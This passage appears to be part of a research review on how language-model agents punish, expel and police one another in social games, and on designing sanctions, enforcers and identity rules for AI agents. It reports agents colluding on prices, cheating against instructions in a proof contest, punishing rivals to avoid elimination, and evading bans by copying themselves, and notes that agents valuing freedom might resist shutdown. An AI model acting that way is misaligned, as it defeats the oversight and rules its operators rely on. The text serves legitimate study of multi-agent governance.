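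But some of the same models punish readily in other games, which a general reluctance to do harm can't explain. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, let models give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had behaved badly. In one game, that player had failed to return the model's generosity. In the other, the player had taken points from a third player, and the model was a bystander. GPT-4o was tested in both games and in two of the studies above.

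| Game | Price of taking one point from the target | Other ways to respond | How often GPT-4o punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander to a theft | 0.2 | None | 98 of 100 trials |
| Victim of ingratitude | 0.2 | None | 13 of 100 trials |
| Donor game | 0.5 | Giving less | 1.65% of encounters |
| Public goods with a choice of group | 0.33 | Rewards, contributing less, leaving | Almost never |

The first two rows have the same model and the same price for punishing, so neither can explain the difference between them. But the offences differ, and taking from someone may count as worse than failing to give, whoever the victim is. In the last two games, punishing costs more and there are other ways to respond. There was also little to punish in the public goods game, because no GPT-4o agent ever contributed five tokens or fewer.

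Liu and colleagues found that all four models they tested were more willing than people to punish an unfair division. The models punished even a 16 to 14 split at a high rate, and were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. Each agent was told to play a person with a given age and personality, so the agents may have been imitating how people are supposed to react to unfairness. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also found high rates of punishment by bystanders in several models, especially DeepSeek-V3.

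*Outraged AI* told its agents that every division involved new players, so punishing could bring them no later benefit, yet they punished often. These bystander games are therefore also evidence against the idea that language models rarely punish because they have no stake in the future. The models may instead lack the habit of using punishment to change later behaviour, which repeated games reward. Although the points are worth nothing to a model, the option to keep them still affects its choices. In Chen's experiments, that option reduced the median favouritism produced by group names alone from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

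Model weakness explains poorly targeted punishment better than it explains infrequent punishment. In Teo's study, only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Chen found that 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favoured the group member. More reasoning has no consistent effect on punishment. Li and Shirado found that reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude models depended on the game.

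The most direct test of whether training makes models reluctant to punish would compare a model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. Teo made this comparison for contributions, and the models with the extra training started out more cooperative. The punishment results cover only models that already had this training.

### Newer models and agents trained on the game

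Most of the tests of costly punishment described here used models from 2024 and early 2025. Chen's tests included the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but offered agents disavowal and withholding instead. In a smaller set of trials, all agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 paid to disavow a cheater, compared with 12% of those running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none of those running Opus 5.5. The two more capable Claude models were much less willing to pay than nearly all of the OpenAI models, which suggests that the models' training matters, not just their ability.

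It is also unclear how a language model would behave if it were trained on the game itself. Researchers have begun to apply reinforcement learning to language models in social games, as in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), but no published study appears to have given such agents a costly option to punish. Such an agent would start with an advantage over a grid-world learner, because it might target free-riders from the first episode. But the benefits of punishing would still be delayed and shared, so even if GPT-4o initially punished thieves 98% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning could well eliminate the habit.

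## Language-model agents that write rules on penalties and expulsion

Agents that seldom give up their own payoff to punish others may still favour rules that impose penalties. In two studies from 2026, language-model agents wrote the rules for their own groups and readily proposed penalties. In the first study, however, no group proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. In the second, agents often proposed expelling members but voted down nearly every expulsion that would take effect immediately.

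### Rules by vote and rules by search

*Internal vs. External* compared two ways of writing rules for groups of six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Under deliberation, a group started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group adopted by majority vote without debate. Under evolution, a search program had the same model write and revise sets of rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the ones that scored best. After 30 rounds, new groups received the winning rules and could not change them. A third set of groups had no rules.

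The agents played three games. In the first, a public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.5. Agents could spend up to three tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent took three from the target. In the second game, two teams gathered materials on a grid and could attack or steal. In the third, agents traded goods. Every ten turns, an automated overseer removed the worst-performing agent, which in the public goods game was the poorest.

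Agents did not propose costly peer punishment in any of the 30 deliberation runs (ten in each game), but in 29 they adopted penalties for an outside authority to impose. (The paper's text gives the share as roughly half, but its run-by-run table marks 29.) One group in the public goods game required each member to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth, with any shortfall deducted automatically. A group in the grid world required two contributions every five turns, took 5% off the share of anyone who fell short, and assigned first-time offenders a mentor.

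The simulation did not carry out these penalties. The overseer only removed agents, so members read that a deduction would follow and then decided for themselves whether to comply.

The search produced much blunter rules. Its best set for the public goods game told agents to do three things:

- contribute all 10 tokens every round;
- spend one token on punishing a player who gave less than 10 in the round before, and never more than one token a round;
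- announce every round that they would contribute everything.

### What the rules did for cooperation

The study scores each run's stability as 0.5 times its productivity, plus 0.3 times its survival rate, minus 0.2 times its conflict. In the public goods game, productivity is the agents' average wealth as a share of what full cooperation would earn, and conflict is the share of all tokens that agents spend on punishment. The last two rows of this table are estimates derived from the published scores.

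| Public goods game | No rules | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability score | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Average contribution, out of 10 tokens | 1.2 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Tokens spent on punishment per game | 45 | 28 | About 0 |

Deliberation roughly tripled contributions, even though nobody enforced the penalties. With the evolved rules, agents gave almost everything. Evolution also did best in the grid world, where it scored 0.458 against 0.319 for deliberation. One of its rules there was not to attack or steal unless attacked that turn. In the trading game, neither method clearly helped.

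The estimates of punishment need explaining because the paper lists a conflict score of zero for every public goods run, yet its stability scores are slightly too low for that. The version of the game with a multiplier of 1 provides a check, since contributions there move tokens between agents without changing the total. Groups without rules received 1,800 tokens in total and finished with about 230 fewer. Only punishment destroys tokens, and it destroys four for each one spent, which implies that agents spent about 58 on it. The gap in the stability scores gives the same number.

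So agents that never proposed peer punishment did use it, though they may not have used it on free-riders. With a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys tokens, and the groups without rules contributed almost nothing. By the same calculation, they still spent about 70 tokens per game on punishment. The overseer removes the poorest agent, so a player can protect itself by making a rival poorer, and many were probably doing this. As with the time-out beam in 2017, agents seem to have used punishment for a purpose that had little to do with offences.

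*Internal vs. External* attributes much of evolution's advantage to its punishment rule, but the evidence for this is weak. Agents with the evolved rules hardly punished anyone, so the rule could have worked only as a threat. The first rule already required every agent to contribute 10 tokens, and the agents may just have obeyed it. A run with the same rules minus the punishment would have shown whether the threat made a difference.

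The evolved rules also failed when cooperation stopped being useful. With the multiplier at 0.75, agents kept contributing as the rules instructed and scored 0.477, below groups with no rules (0.513) and groups that deliberated (0.536). Deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it.

### Why nobody proposed peer punishment

Almost every group wrote sanctions against its own members, which counts against the paper's explanation that self-governing groups are reluctant to do so. But the groups did not require anyone to pay for a sanction and impose it.

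The agents might have done so for less interesting reasons. Only ten of the 30 runs used the game with a punishment action, and agents in those runs could already punish without a rule. Punishing also makes an agent poorer and so more likely to be the next one removed. A penalty from the overseer takes nothing from the other members, so any agent that believed the overseer would impose it had good reason to prefer it. Similarly, a shared punishment fund can limit second-order free-riding among people.

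The two methods also used different prompts. The search prompt listed the punishment action, what the punisher gives up to use it, its effect, and the scoring formula. The amendment prompt mentioned none of these and asked agents to consider who was being eliminated and why.

The search used the same model as the agents, GPT-OSS-120B, so when asked to design rules for a high score, this model will write one that tells agents to punish one another. This is evidence against a fixed reluctance to use punishment. But the search tried many candidates and kept the best, so it might have found such a rule even if the model seldom suggested one.

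### Laws written as code

In the other study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the laws that agents wrote did take effect. Five agents managed a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish per round to survive, and the fish left in the lake doubled after every round, up to the lake's capacity.

Capacity determined how many agents the lake could feed. At a capacity of 100, the lake could yield 50 fish a round, more than the 35 that five agents needed. In a harder version, capacity fell to 65, which left just enough fish for the whole game if agents saved early. In the harshest version, it fell to 56, and the yield of 28 fish a round could feed four agents but not five.

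After each round of fishing, agents discussed what to do, and each could propose a law as a short Python program. A law could limit catches, move fish between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member by setting its status to inactive. One law written by Qwen 3.5 Flash divided the fish stock by seven to calculate how many agents it could feed, then expelled every agent past that number on the list.

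The system first ran each law on a copy of the game. It rejected laws that created fish from nothing or removed everyone and gave the author two chances to fix them. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the names of any agents it would expel. A law that won a majority ran again at the start of every later round.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, running each model five times on each version. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws reached the end without anybody starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the share was 2.5% (one run in 40) for groups that could make laws and zero for those that could not.

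The agents had no trouble thinking of expulsion. They had trouble passing it.

| Type of law | Share of all proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would not happen yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this. In the harshest version, 118 bills named victims, and 91 of those would have expelled at least two of the five voters. Authors were often among the victims of their own bills, because nearly all of them wrote general criteria and learned who met them only from the test run. When agents in this version voted without extended reasoning, authors supported their own bills 66% of the time if the ballot named others, but only 19% of the time if it named the author.

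Agents that a bill would have spared supported it only 18% of the time, so self-interest isn't the whole explanation. In that version without extra resources or reasoning, only one bill that expelled several members at once passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the bill, which removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of those four voted for it, and the remaining agent reached the end without starving.

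Other changes helped more than majority rule alone. When the treasury started with 100 fish, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and 27.5% of groups in the harshest version finished without starvation, mostly by sharing the reserve. With extended reasoning, the same percentage succeeded, but agents proposed and passed more expulsions, and every successful group had reduced its membership.

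### The same exile, now or later

Laws that expel somebody later might pass more often because they are better laws or because healthier groups propose them. To rule out these explanations, Rehm took one law from a completed run and changed nothing except when it applied. If the fish stock fell to a certain level, the law limited everybody's catch and expelled any agent whose last catch and savings totaled less than seven fish.

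With a high threshold, the law took effect at once, and the ballot named the agent the law would expel. The law had no immediate effect when the threshold was 10 fish, so the ballot listed none. Rehm also made a harmless counterpart of each version, which helped the agent that fell short instead of expelling it.

| When the law applies | Approval if it expels the agent | Approval if it helps the agent |
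|---|---|---|
| At once, with the agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Only if the stock falls to 10 | 54.7% | 63.0% |

Approval was about 52 percentage points lower for expelling somebody than for helping them when the effect was immediate, but only about 8 points lower when it was deferred. Deferral raised approval in seven of the eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most, rejecting all 60 immediate expulsions and approving all 60 deferred ones.

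A follow-up separately varied whether the ballot named the agent to be expelled and when the expulsion would happen. In one new version, the ballot stated that the law would remove one agent immediately but didn't name the agent. In another, the ballot named the agent that the law would expel later if the stock fell far enough.

| Approval of the expulsion | Another agent, unnamed | Another agent, named | The voter, unnamed | The voter, named |
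|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect at once | 16.0% | 14.8% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| Deferred | 56.1% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 15.3% |

Naming another agent as the one to be expelled changed approval little on average, though models varied, while naming the voter lowered it a lot. Agents objected mainly to expulsions that would happen immediately and to their own expulsion. Reluctance to expel an identifiable victim was probably not the main obstacle, since naming a peer would then have lowered approval much more than it did.

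### Whether the voters understood

Agents approved deferred exile even though most voters seem to have noticed it. Voters could read in the ballot summary that the law would deactivate agents, and 67% of them referred to the removal when they explained their vote. Only 2.7% of voters on the harmless twin used such words, so the references were not stock phrasing.

Rehm then replaced the summary with the law's full source code, which contains the line that expels the agent. The share of voters who mentioned removal rose to 80%. Approval of the deferred law fell from 74% to 35%, but it remained more popular than the immediate law, which fell from 12% to 4%. The harmless laws also became less popular, so voters seem to have been warier of code in general.

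These checks show that most voters knew what the law could do, but not that they knew whom it would affect. The ballot listed each agent's last catch, so a voter could work out that it was the one below the limit. Among voters whom a deferred law would expel, 54% approved it when it did not name them and 15% when it did. Many evidently understood the rule but did not apply it to themselves.

Deferring expulsion also makes the law milder, because nobody leaves if the stock never falls to 10. Across all the live games, a member was removed after 28 of the 31 enacted laws that had named a victim, but after only 24 of the 66 that had not. A voter that accepts a remote risk of exile but rejects a certain one may therefore be responding to the lower risk rather than to how the ballot looks. Rehm concludes that the form of the choice matters more than the agents' ethics, but a law that was certain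 to expel somebody in a fixed later round would test this better.

### Exile without an offence

Approval of an immediate, named expulsion also depended heavily on the law. In a separate experiment, Rehm used a simpler bill that only expelled one named agent, and the ballot explained whether the lake could feed all five. Agents approved it about half the time when it expelled somebody else, averaged over the three scarcity levels and over runs with and without extended reasoning. That is far above the 15% in the table, so these models do not generally refuse to expel a peer openly.

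In these votes, approval of a peer's removal fell by 10 points when the ballot included a short note that the expelled agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points when the note instead stated that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, because the bill met none of these conditions.

The agent facing expulsion had done nothing wrong in any of these ballots. The replayed law expelled the agent that had caught too little, and other laws selected agents by position in a list or time in the group. Exile in this fishery is therefore a way to reduce demand. The results provide considerable evidence about the agents' willingness to exclude innocent members, but very little about whether they would punish offenders. Their response to the due-process note suggests that it would matter to them whether a member had done something wrong.

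The agents' willingness to accept their own expulsion was even less stable. In the harshest conditions, 34% voted for it when given no note. A note urging them to put their own survival first reduced this to 2.5%, and one praising sacrifice for the community raised it to 91%. Besides appealing to duty, the second note endorsed expulsion and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded.

### Reports and votes in larger groups

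*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some agents did cheat, against explicit instructions. One hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with credit for whoever first submitted an accepted proof. About 14% of the agents cheated, but more (24%) reported the cheating or warned others. The other 62% never learned of it.

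Some agents wanted the agents that cheated to lose credit and the affected problems to be reopened, but they had no power to do either, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. Warning others and filing complaints took time away from an agent's own proofs, and at least one honest agent stopped work until the problem was fixed. These agents therefore gave up working time to oppose an offence, but the experiment could not show whether they would have accepted a loss to fine anyone. It also tested only one model, in one setting with an unusually clear rule.

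*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes Emergence World 2, an experiment by the startup Emergence AI in which agents based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models lived in seven simulated worlds for 16 days. Emergence's researchers exposed them to phishing and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not report what that agent had done, how many voted or how often this happened, so it is unclear whether the vote was a punishment.

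*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the platform's first edition, agents could propose sanctions at a town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% approval. The platform then put the decision into effect, so no voter had to carry it out or give up anything to enforce it. A yes vote may also mean little, since agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 voted in favour 98% of the time across 58 proposals, according to Emergence AI's report on that edition, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. In another case, an agent cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The company presents these as illustrations and makes no causal claims about the models.

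### Punishment, or having to do the punishing

Together, these studies and the games in which models readily punished thieves are strong evidence that language-model agents do not avoid using punishment as such. Even the most popular laws in Rehm's fishery relied on punishment. By default, the system confiscated everything an agent caught above its limit, so agents that voted for a catch limit were also voting for an automatic fine.

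The idea that agents object only to doing the punishing themselves fits the rules they wrote in *Internal vs. External*, but not how they behaved. Groups without rules spent tokens on hurting one another, probably to stay ahead of the overseer. Agents may be willing to hurt a rival for their own benefit without thinking to make it a duty. They may also just prefer penalties that somebody else pays for.

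The effect of visibility is also hard to isolate. Agents were much more willing to approve exile when it lay in the future, but the delay also made exile less certain. Naming the victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter.

A cleaner test would give a group proof that one member had broken a rule, then have the others vote on the same fine under different conditions. The test would vary whether an overseer or the voters imposed the fine, whether the voters had to pay for it to be imposed, and whether it was imposed immediately or in a fixed later round. If approval fell when voters had to impose the fine themselves but not when they only had to pay, that would suggest a dislike of punishing in person. If it fell only when they had to pay, second-order free-riding would be enough to explain the result.

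## Designing sanctions for AI agents

Selfish agents punish when doing so increases their own reward, whether or not the target has done anything wrong. A designer who wants agents to police one another therefore has to ensure that punishing increases an agent's reward when, and only when, the target is an offender. Few experiments have tested complete systems of this kind on AI agents, and most recent work consists of proposals.

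### When an enforcer should act

Suppose an agent believes with probability p that another agent is guilty of an offence. Punishing costs it k. If the punishment removes the target for a while, the punisher gains b from its absence. An institution pays the punisher s for a correct sanction and charges it f for a wrong one. Punishing pays when

ps + b − k − (1 − p)f > 0.

Without the institution, s and f are zero, so the target's guilt no longer affects the decision. An agent punishes anybody if b > k, as when agents tagged rivals to get their apples in 2017, and nobody if b < k.

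With the institution, the agent punishes when p is greater than (k + f − b)/(s + f). The payments separate the guilty from the innocent only if s + b exceeds k, so that the agent gains by punishing a target that is certainly guilty, and k + f exceeds b, so that it loses by punishing one that is certainly innocent.

Fines and time-outs therefore need different institutions. A fine brings the punisher little or no private gain, so the designer mainly needs to reward correct sanctions. A time-out may already benefit the punisher, in which case the designer mainly needs to penalize wrong ones. The fines in this table use the cost of 20 and the bounty of 35 from *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The time-outs use the earlier example of two agents sharing a patch, where the shooter lost 0.15 apples by aiming and gained 1.25 from its rival's absence.

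| Sanction | k | b | s | f | Agent punishes when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, no institution | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never punishes |
| Fine, bounty | 20 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 4/7, or 57% |
| Fine, bounty and penalty | 20 | 0 | 35 | 115 | 90% |
| Time-out, no institution | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | Always punishes |
| Time-out, small penalty | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Time-out, large penalty | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0 | 11 | 90% |

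In effect, s and f set a standard of proof. A high standard protects innocent agents, but it also leaves an offender unpunished when the enforcer is only 80% sure of its guilt.

This applies even to a learning agent without explicit beliefs, for which p is the share of offenders among the targets that look alike to it. Agents in the 2017 commons game could not recognise past offenders, so they could have learned little about whom to spare even with a well-chosen s and f. The institution therefore has to make offences visible as well as pay for punishing them.

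### Taking the profit out of exclusion

A designer can reduce b instead of penalizing wrong sanctions. For example, the institution could hold the excluded agent's share in reserve until the agent returns, so that nobody gains from its absence. But in the time-out example this would also remove the only reason to punish, so the institution would have to reward each correct sanction with at least 0.15 apples.

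The size of b also depends on who enforces the sanction. A supplier that gets a competitor suspended may win its customers, whereas a customer that stops buying from that competitor loses a source of goods and so has less reason to invent an offence.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that counterparties, the agents on the other side of a deal, impose the sanctions. An agent that observed a breach would report it. Once somebody had verified the breach, each counterparty would restrict what it lets the offender do, in proportion to the breach, and would lift the restriction after the offender had made amends.

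Blycha and colleagues take the idea for their sanction from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti of the Ituri forest in central Africa. A hunter named Cephu set his net in front of the others' to catch the game first. The band took the meat, and for several hours nobody would speak to him. He joined the singing that night and was a full member again. Critics have accused Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, but Blycha and colleagues use the episode only for the structure of the sanction. They have not tested their version on AI agents, and they list false and collusive reports among the things a simulation should measure.

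Another way to bring b to zero is to use enforcers that don't compete with the agents they watch. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest dedicated overseer agents with no stake in the reward the other agents pursue. An overseer still needs an incentive to act, so its designers would have to train it to detect offences or reward it for doing so.

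### Peers or a central enforcer

A central enforcer avoids second-order free-riding because no member has to volunteer to punish. Language-model agents also seem to accept one, since the self-governing groups in *Internal vs. External* wrote penalties for an overseer to impose.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Pairs of language-model agents ran two firms that sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. One condition had no intervention, and another added a written ban on collusion to the prompt. In the third, a program checked the public results for signs of market division and imposed penalties from a published list, escalating from a warning to fines and suspension.

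The researchers ran 90 simulations per condition, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in combination. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without intervention and 5.6% with the enforcer. Average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

A sanction deters collusion only if the chance of detection times the loss from the sanction is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns a firm 10 extra and the enforcer catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction must cost the firm at least 40.

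This is good evidence that an enforcer can change agents' behaviour in ways that a written rule alone cannot. It is weaker evidence that the fines caused the change, because agents in the enforced condition also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties they faced and advice on how to recover, and they could earn credits towards returning to good standing. A run with the same notices but no fines would help to separate these effects. The enforcer also looked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still holding back output in other ways.

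A central enforcer sees only what reaches its records, whereas peers may see an offence as it happens. One compromise is to let peers report offences and have someone else judge them. Idowu and colleagues propose a bounty for any agent whose report an overseer confirms. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) applies a similar idea to a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. An agent that successfully disputes an entry gains reputation, and one whose dispute fails loses some. This gain and loss correspond to s and f, measured in reputation. New reviewers judge the dispute, so no agent rules on an entry it approved.

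### Fines, restrictions and bans

A fine works only if its target cares about losing the money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't necessarily share the interests that make punishment work on people, and that giving them those interests could be dangerous. An agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

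Reinforcement learners can lose reward during training, so penalties can affect what they learn. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and others in which agents set prices for competing platforms and learned to keep them high without any agreement. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalize agents for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and approached zero when it was large. However, this method requires control over how the agents learn, and a market operator will rarely have that control over other companies' agents.

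An operator does control access. For agents that collude, Idowu and colleagues propose three levels of exclusion:

- Under soft exclusion, the agent keeps working but has fewer partners, or trades only in a restricted market, under closer scrutiny.
- Hard exclusion removes the agent for a fixed time or number of interactions, like the time-outs in the grid worlds.
- Permanent debarment is for severe or repeated offences.

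They also suggest taking away particular abilities, such as a communication channel, shared memory or access to a tool. This can be more precise than a ban. If two agents collude through a shared memory, closing it may stop the collusion while both keep working. A ban makes more sense when an agent does harm in everything it does, or when the group can do without its work, as it could in the overcrowded commons game but not in Cleanup.

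### Deterrence and containment

Johnson distinguishes two purposes of a sanction. Deterrence gives an agent or its operator a reason to behave better. Containment limits the damage an agent can do, whether or not its behavior changes. The distinction matters because many AI agents keep no memory from one task to the next, so an agent that has been suspended may not know later that it was suspended, or why.

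Deterrence works only if the target can take the penalty into account. A grid-world learner does this through training, but somebody has to tell a language-model agent about the penalty. The institution can keep a record for the agent, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' enforcer did with its notices, and Johnson's protocol similarly lets agents and operators look up an agent's status. Blycha and colleagues stress that nobody has yet shown that punishing a deployed agent after the fact changes its later behavior.

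The target also needs a lasting identity. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start a new one to escape its debts. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes 1% of a banned model's parameters and releases it under a new name. It is unclear how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

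If a banned agent can return under a new identity, it loses no more than the price of that identity. If cheating gains it 12 and a new identity costs 5, even a permanent ban would not deter it. A deposit that the agent forfeits when caught could, but the deposit would have to exceed 12 if the institution caught every offence, or 24 if it caught half of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. Insurance would deter less than a deposit unless the premium rose after an offence, because otherwise the insurer would bear the loss.

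Reputation has the same weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a record of past conduct is useful only if agents can't return under a fresh identity. Agents may even gain from returning that way. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played social dilemmas with changing partners whose recent moves they could see. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Every agent lacked a record in the first round, so this doesn't directly test how established agents treat a newcomer, but it is a bad sign for a system that relies on agents valuing a good reputation.

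Johnson makes a new identity less useful by giving newcomers little voting weight, barring them from reviewing or disputing entries, and starting them on low-stakes topics. Blycha and colleagues would register every agent to an identifiable person or company and link each authorised copy to the agent that created it. Revoking an agent's authority would then also revoke the authority of its copies. An unregistered copy could still run on someone's own computer, but registered agents would refuse to deal with it.

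If the agent can't be deterred, there must be an owner who bears the loss and can fix or replace it. Johnson's protocol notifies the operator once violations become serious, so that the operator can pause the agent and correct the fault. The operator's corrections do what training does in the grid worlds, but more slowly.

Suspending an agent can contain the damage it does without changing its behavior. Suppose a faulty agent does 3 units of damage and 1 unit of useful work an hour. Suspending it for a day prevents 48 units of net damage, even if it remembers nothing, has no owner and behaves just as badly when it returns. Limiting how often it can act would prevent some of that damage. But if a copy replaces it after an hour, the suspension prevents only 2 units, so the institution still has to control which agents can enter.

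### Graded penalties

Most of the proposals start with a light penalty and increase it for repeated offences, partly because enforcers make mistakes. If a check wrongly flags an innocent agent 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 1% of innocent agents will fail two checks in a row. Giving a warning for the first failure and a fine for the second therefore spares most wrongly flagged agents the fine.

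The drawback of penalties that grow with repeated offences is that an agent may still gain from its early ones. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. If both players cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, it goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore always saves a player one year. The institution gives defectors extra jail time, which increases with their record of violations.

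If each earlier violation adds 0.4 years to the penalty, the first defection carries no extra time, the second 0.4 years and the third 0.8. The agent still gains from all three. The fourth carries 1.2 extra years and is the first from which it does not gain. An agent that could change its identity after every third offence would therefore never face a penalty large enough to stop it. Graded penalties thus depend on lasting identities even more than fixed penalties do.

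The proposals also differ in how an agent can recover its position, and in how far anybody has tested them.

| Proposal | Lightest step | Heaviest step | Way back | Test of the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Warning | Suspension | Time or credits | Simulated markets with language models |
| Idowu and colleagues | Restricted dealings | Permanent ban | Temporary bans expire | None |
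| Johnson | Warning | Ban | Repair, if the agent is faulty | None, because the simulation never used them |
| Blycha and colleagues | Narrower standing | Loss of all authority | Making amends | Simulation under way, no results yet |

Johnson treats faulty agents separately from hostile ones. Errors that look random, such as duplicate submissions or arbitrary votes, suggest a fault, while a consistent bias against good entries suggests intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its work waits in a slow queue, but its record of offences doesn't grow. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary penalties apply, which limits how long a hostile agent could get this milder treatment by faking random errors.

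*From Firms to Computation* also suggests making violations count less over time. This gives a reformed agent a reason to keep complying, but it lets a patient offender space out its violations.

### Wrong verdicts and staged offences

An enforcer's incentives depend on how accurately the institution judges its sanctions. Suppose punishing costs 20, and the institution pays 25 for a correct sanction and charges 25 for a wrong one. If verdicts are perfect, the enforcer acts when it is more than 90% sure that the target is guilty. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, even an enforcer that is certain of the target's guilt expects 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 25 − 20 = 0, so it has no reason to act. A modest error rate can therefore stop enforcement, and if the designer responds by raising the reward for correct sanctions, enforcers will also punish in more doubtful cases.

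Adding reviewers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes in 10% of cases, their majority is wrong in about 3%. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong in 10%. Johnson acknowledges this problem but doesn't require reviewers to use different models.

It may also be hard to tell who is guilty of collusion. Two pricing agents can settle on high prices without communicating, and Idowu and colleagues note that similar training alone can make agents behave alike. They worry that harsh penalties would then discourage useful cooperation too.

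Agents might also file false reports to harm competitors, or file more reports than anyone can check. Johnson limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period and charges for those that are rejected. The charge discourages honest mistakes as well as malicious reports, because the protocol treats every rejected dispute as frivolous.

A bounty also creates the risk that two agents stage an offence and share the proceeds. In the berry game, the bounty came out of the offender's loss, so a pair that staged an offence would only lose 20, the cost of punishing. If the bounty comes from outside the pair, staging an offence is profitable whenever the bounty plus the gain from the offence exceeds the cost of punishing plus the offender's penalty. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's profitable version, the cost and penalty came to 13 and the punisher was repaid 12, so a pair would have profited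 from staging any offence worth more than 1 to them. Taking the bounty from the offender is safer, if the offender has something to take.

Idowu and colleagues describe the same danger in leniency programmes, which do not punish the first colluder to confess. Agents could take turns colluding and confessing if the reward for confessing were too large.

### The mediator that nobody joined

Even a sound threat may fail if learning agents have to volunteer to carry it out. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* by comparing two kinds of mediators, programs that act on behalf of any agent that delegates to them.

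The Punishing Mediator plays the best joint strategy if every agent delegates. If any agent doesn't, the mediator uses those that did to hurt that agent as much as possible. The Pareto Mediator tries to make the delegating agents better off as a group without leaving any of them worse off than if it had not intervened. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, two agents that choose to defect but also delegate get 2 each. If only one delegates, the mediator doesn't change the outcome.

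Independent learners played a two-player version of Cleanup with either a Pareto Mediator or a Punishing Mediator. At the first step of each episode, an agent could hand control to the mediator for the rest of the episode. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator 100% of the time, and both the average reward and the reward of the worse-off agent were much higher than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. With it, the average reward was about the same as without a mediator, but the worse-off agent did much worse.

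In theory, the Punishing Mediator also has an equilibrium in which every agent delegates, but it is hard to reach. An agent that delegates while the other stays out punishes without compensation (k above zero, s at zero), and both do badly. If untrained agents delegate half the time, an agent that delegates will have a partner that also delegates in half of those episodes. With ten agents, all nine others would delegate in only one of every 512.

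This mediator punished agents as harshly as it could, and it did so for refusing to join rather than for neglecting the river, so the experiment is not evidence against penalties in general. In random two-player, two-action games, the same mediator did as well as its rival.

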